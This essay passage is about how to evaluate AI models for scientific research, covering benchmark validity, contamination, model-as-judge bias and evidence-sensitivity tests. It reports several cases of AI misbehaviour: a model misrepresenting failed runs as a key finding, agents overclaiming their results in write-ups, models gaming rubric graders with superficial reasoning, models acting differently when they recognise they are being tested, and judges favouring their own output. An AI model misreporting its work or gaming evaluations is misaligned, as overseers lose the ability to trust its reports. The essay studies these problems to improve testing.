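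The letter exempts management and operating contracts, citing the complexity of applying the policy to basic and applied research, and promises further guidance. The department's national laboratories mostly run under such contracts, so a rule that puts scientific inquiry first left out much of the department's own science, where one would most want a standard of truth. This somewhat supports the view of Thais and colleagues that general rules don't transfer easily to research.

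The clause's principles of truth and neutrality can also conflict. By default, a system's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The belief that the Earth is flat is a viewpoint, and any accurate answer about the Earth's shape disadvantages it. A reasonable official would read "viewpoint" as "political viewpoint" and put accuracy first. But many factual questions have become political, and the clause doesn't specify which principle takes priority when an accurate answer favours one side.

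### Right answers, wrong methods

Even when the rules are well written, someone has to test whether a model follows them. Most tests of AI compare a model's answer with the correct one, but a right answer doesn't prove that the method was right, as the misread ferritin showed. A report can also be bad research even if all its figures are correct.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which the research institute Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's ordinary work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure matched the data, so a grader could catch the mistake only by asking why the runs had failed.

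Grading the reasoning as well as the answer should catch more such mistakes. FrontierScience, a benchmark that OpenAI released in December 2025, does this for 60 research tasks written by scientists. Each task has a ten-point rubric that covers intermediate steps, and a model passes with seven points or more. GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of these tasks and 77% of the benchmark's olympiad questions, which have short, easily checked answers. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much flawed reasoning an answer key misses. Newer models probably score higher on both sets.

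A model can also learn to make its reasoning look good without learning to reason well. Training rewards the text that a grader sees, and the experiments with hidden hints showed that this text can leave out what produced the answer. If a rubric gives a point for considering other explanations, a model can earn it with a paragraph that raises two weak alternatives and dismisses them. A careful expert would notice this, but might miss it with two hundred reports to grade.

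Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, judged AI agents by their results rather than by what they wrote. They asked the agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen, and measured how much each invention improved performance. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, even though the agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and a grader who read only the agents' write-ups would apparently have thought much better of their work.

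### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Thais and colleagues think many scientific benchmarks lack it, because their tasks don't represent the work they are meant to represent. One of their examples is MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The questions provide a tidy summary and a short list of possible diagnoses, which a doctor doesn't get when a patient arrives, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would be a good doctor.

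Two benchmarks produce conflicting results on whether AI can reproduce scientific research, perhaps mostly because "reproduce" means something different in each. AI does well on CORE-Bench, which supplies the original researchers' code and asks an agent to get it running. It does badly on ReplicationBench, which uses astronomy papers and asks the agent to redo parts of the research. Both skills are useful, but only the second is close to what most scientists mean by replication.

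Publishing a benchmark can weaken it, because developers may train on its questions or very similar ones. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, compared models on a public benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations and on its own private, extended version.

| Model | Public benchmark | Held-back version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
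| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The drops alone are weak evidence, because the new tasks may be harder and Mercor benefits if people distrust public benchmarks. The change in ranking is more interesting, since Fable 5 comes last of these five on the public benchmark and first on the new tasks. Someone who chose a model by its public score would have rejected the one that did best on unfamiliar tasks.

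In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks in November and found that none met the standard the institute expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the hand-graded tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A single employer's tasks aren't a fair sample of all work, but a 17-point gap between models that benchmarks rate as roughly equal suggests that the benchmarks miss something important.

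Epoch also reviews other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a batch of these reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Reviewers verified one benchmark and judged three flawed, while four others lacked enough published information for a verdict. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### When a model is the judge

Grading by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge. OpenAI did this for the research tasks in FrontierScience, and constitutional AI depends on it. But the judge may have the same faults as the model it grades.

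Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious flaw in a model used as a judge, because a developer who trained a model on these judgments would teach it to ignore the better example.

The preference has several possible causes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which models rated their own writing and judgements above those of other models. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a strong model's answers are often better. But the bias towards a model's own judgements, and towards those of related models, remained after researchers accounted for quality. Models may also prefer text that seems familiar.

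Hong's finding is harder to explain as good taste, because the human work was better. But it may not involve anything like vanity, since a model that thinks cluttered arguments are clear will both write them and rate them highly. People do this too, which is why authors don't referee their own papers.

A judge that tends to miss the same flaws as the model it grades can be worse than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose an assistant overlooks a confounding factor, such as the processing dates, in 30% of its reports. If the judge also overlooked such factors 30% of the time, independently of the assistant, 9% of all reports would pass with the flaw (0.3 × 0.3). If the judge has similar training and misses 80% of the factors the assistant missed, the figure is 24% (0.3 × 0.8). The judge may still agree with experts on most reports, since most reports don't have the flaw.

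Testers can tell favouritism from poor judgement by showing the judge one of its own wrong answers and an equally wrong answer from another model. A judge that approves both is a poor judge of that question, while one that approves only its own answer is biased.

Using a judge from another company helps with favouritism but may not help much with shared blind spots, since many models learn from similar text. It is probably safest to have experts also grade a random sample of the reports and to examine where they disagree with the judge. Even if they agree on 95% of the reports, the other 5% could all contain a hidden confounder, which would suggest that the judge is unreliable on that kind of flaw.

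### Changing only the evidence

A tester can avoid some of these problems by studying how a model's answers change, as the physicists did when they swapped the jets in the autoencoder's training data. For example, to test the norm that confidence should follow the evidence, the tester works out in advance how far the model's confidence should move, then changes the evidence while keeping the topic and wording fixed.

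The question could be about an invented illness, so that the model can't rely on anything it has read. One in five patients with certain symptoms has the illness. A blood test is positive for 80% of people who have it and for some other percentage of people who don't. A patient with the symptoms tests positive. How likely is it that the patient has the illness?

The tester asks this three times, with false-positive rates of 2%, 20% and 80%. The patient's starting odds are 1 to 4, and a positive result multiplies them by 40, 4 or 1. The correct answers are therefore 91%, 50% and 20%. Here are the answers of two imaginary models:

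| False positives | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 84% |

Model B gives nearly the same answer however informative the test is, perhaps because it has learned that positive results usually mean illness. Both models still look good on the first version.

A simple score compares how far each model moved with how far it should have moved. Because Bayes' theorem multiplies odds, it makes sense to measure the movement in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

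sensitivity = change in the model's log odds ÷ change in the correct log odds

Between the last row and the first, the correct log odds rise by ln 40, or about 3.69. Model A's rise by 3.30, a sensitivity of 0.89. Model B's rise by 0.33, a sensitivity of 0.09. A sensitivity of 1 is ideal, and anything higher means the model overreacts. The tester should report sensitivity alongside a measure of accuracy, since a model could move by the right amount and still be too confident throughout. The tester should also ask each version many times, because a model's answers vary.

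This version is easy in one way, since the question supplies every number. A harder version could use the blood samples. In one report, technicians process all the samples from sick people on Monday and all the others on Tuesday. In the other, they process half of each group on each day. Everything else is identical, including the difference found between the groups. No formula gives the exact confidence a model should have that the illness caused the difference, but it should clearly be lower for the first report. As a control, a third report could replace Monday and Tuesday with Wednesday and Thursday, which shouldn't change the model's confidence. A model that ignored the evidence and raised or lowered its confidence at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the direction right for all of ten unrelated pairs of reports.

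A pass would be good evidence that the model's confidence responds to the evidence in the right direction, because nothing else changed. It would be better evidence than the model's own explanation, and the test doesn't require a judge.

A pass wouldn't show that the model would look for the processing dates if the report left them out, as the laboratory needed it to. It also wouldn't show that the model uses evidence equally well on topics where it has strong prior opinions, or that its advice would reflect the confidence it states. A model might also have learned to solve this kind of puzzle without handling real reports any better, so testers would need to keep inventing new puzzles.

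Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model that is already sure of a fact, such as the capital of Austria, shouldn't change its view much. The invented illness avoids this problem, which questions about real medicine would raise.

The Department of Energy's clause calls for almost the reverse of this test. In a "prompt-pair" test for political bias, the tester typically changes which side a question favours, keeps the rest the same, and expects the answer to be equally fair. A chatbot that answered every question with "experts disagree" would easily pass, but it would fail a test in which the answer should change with the evidence.
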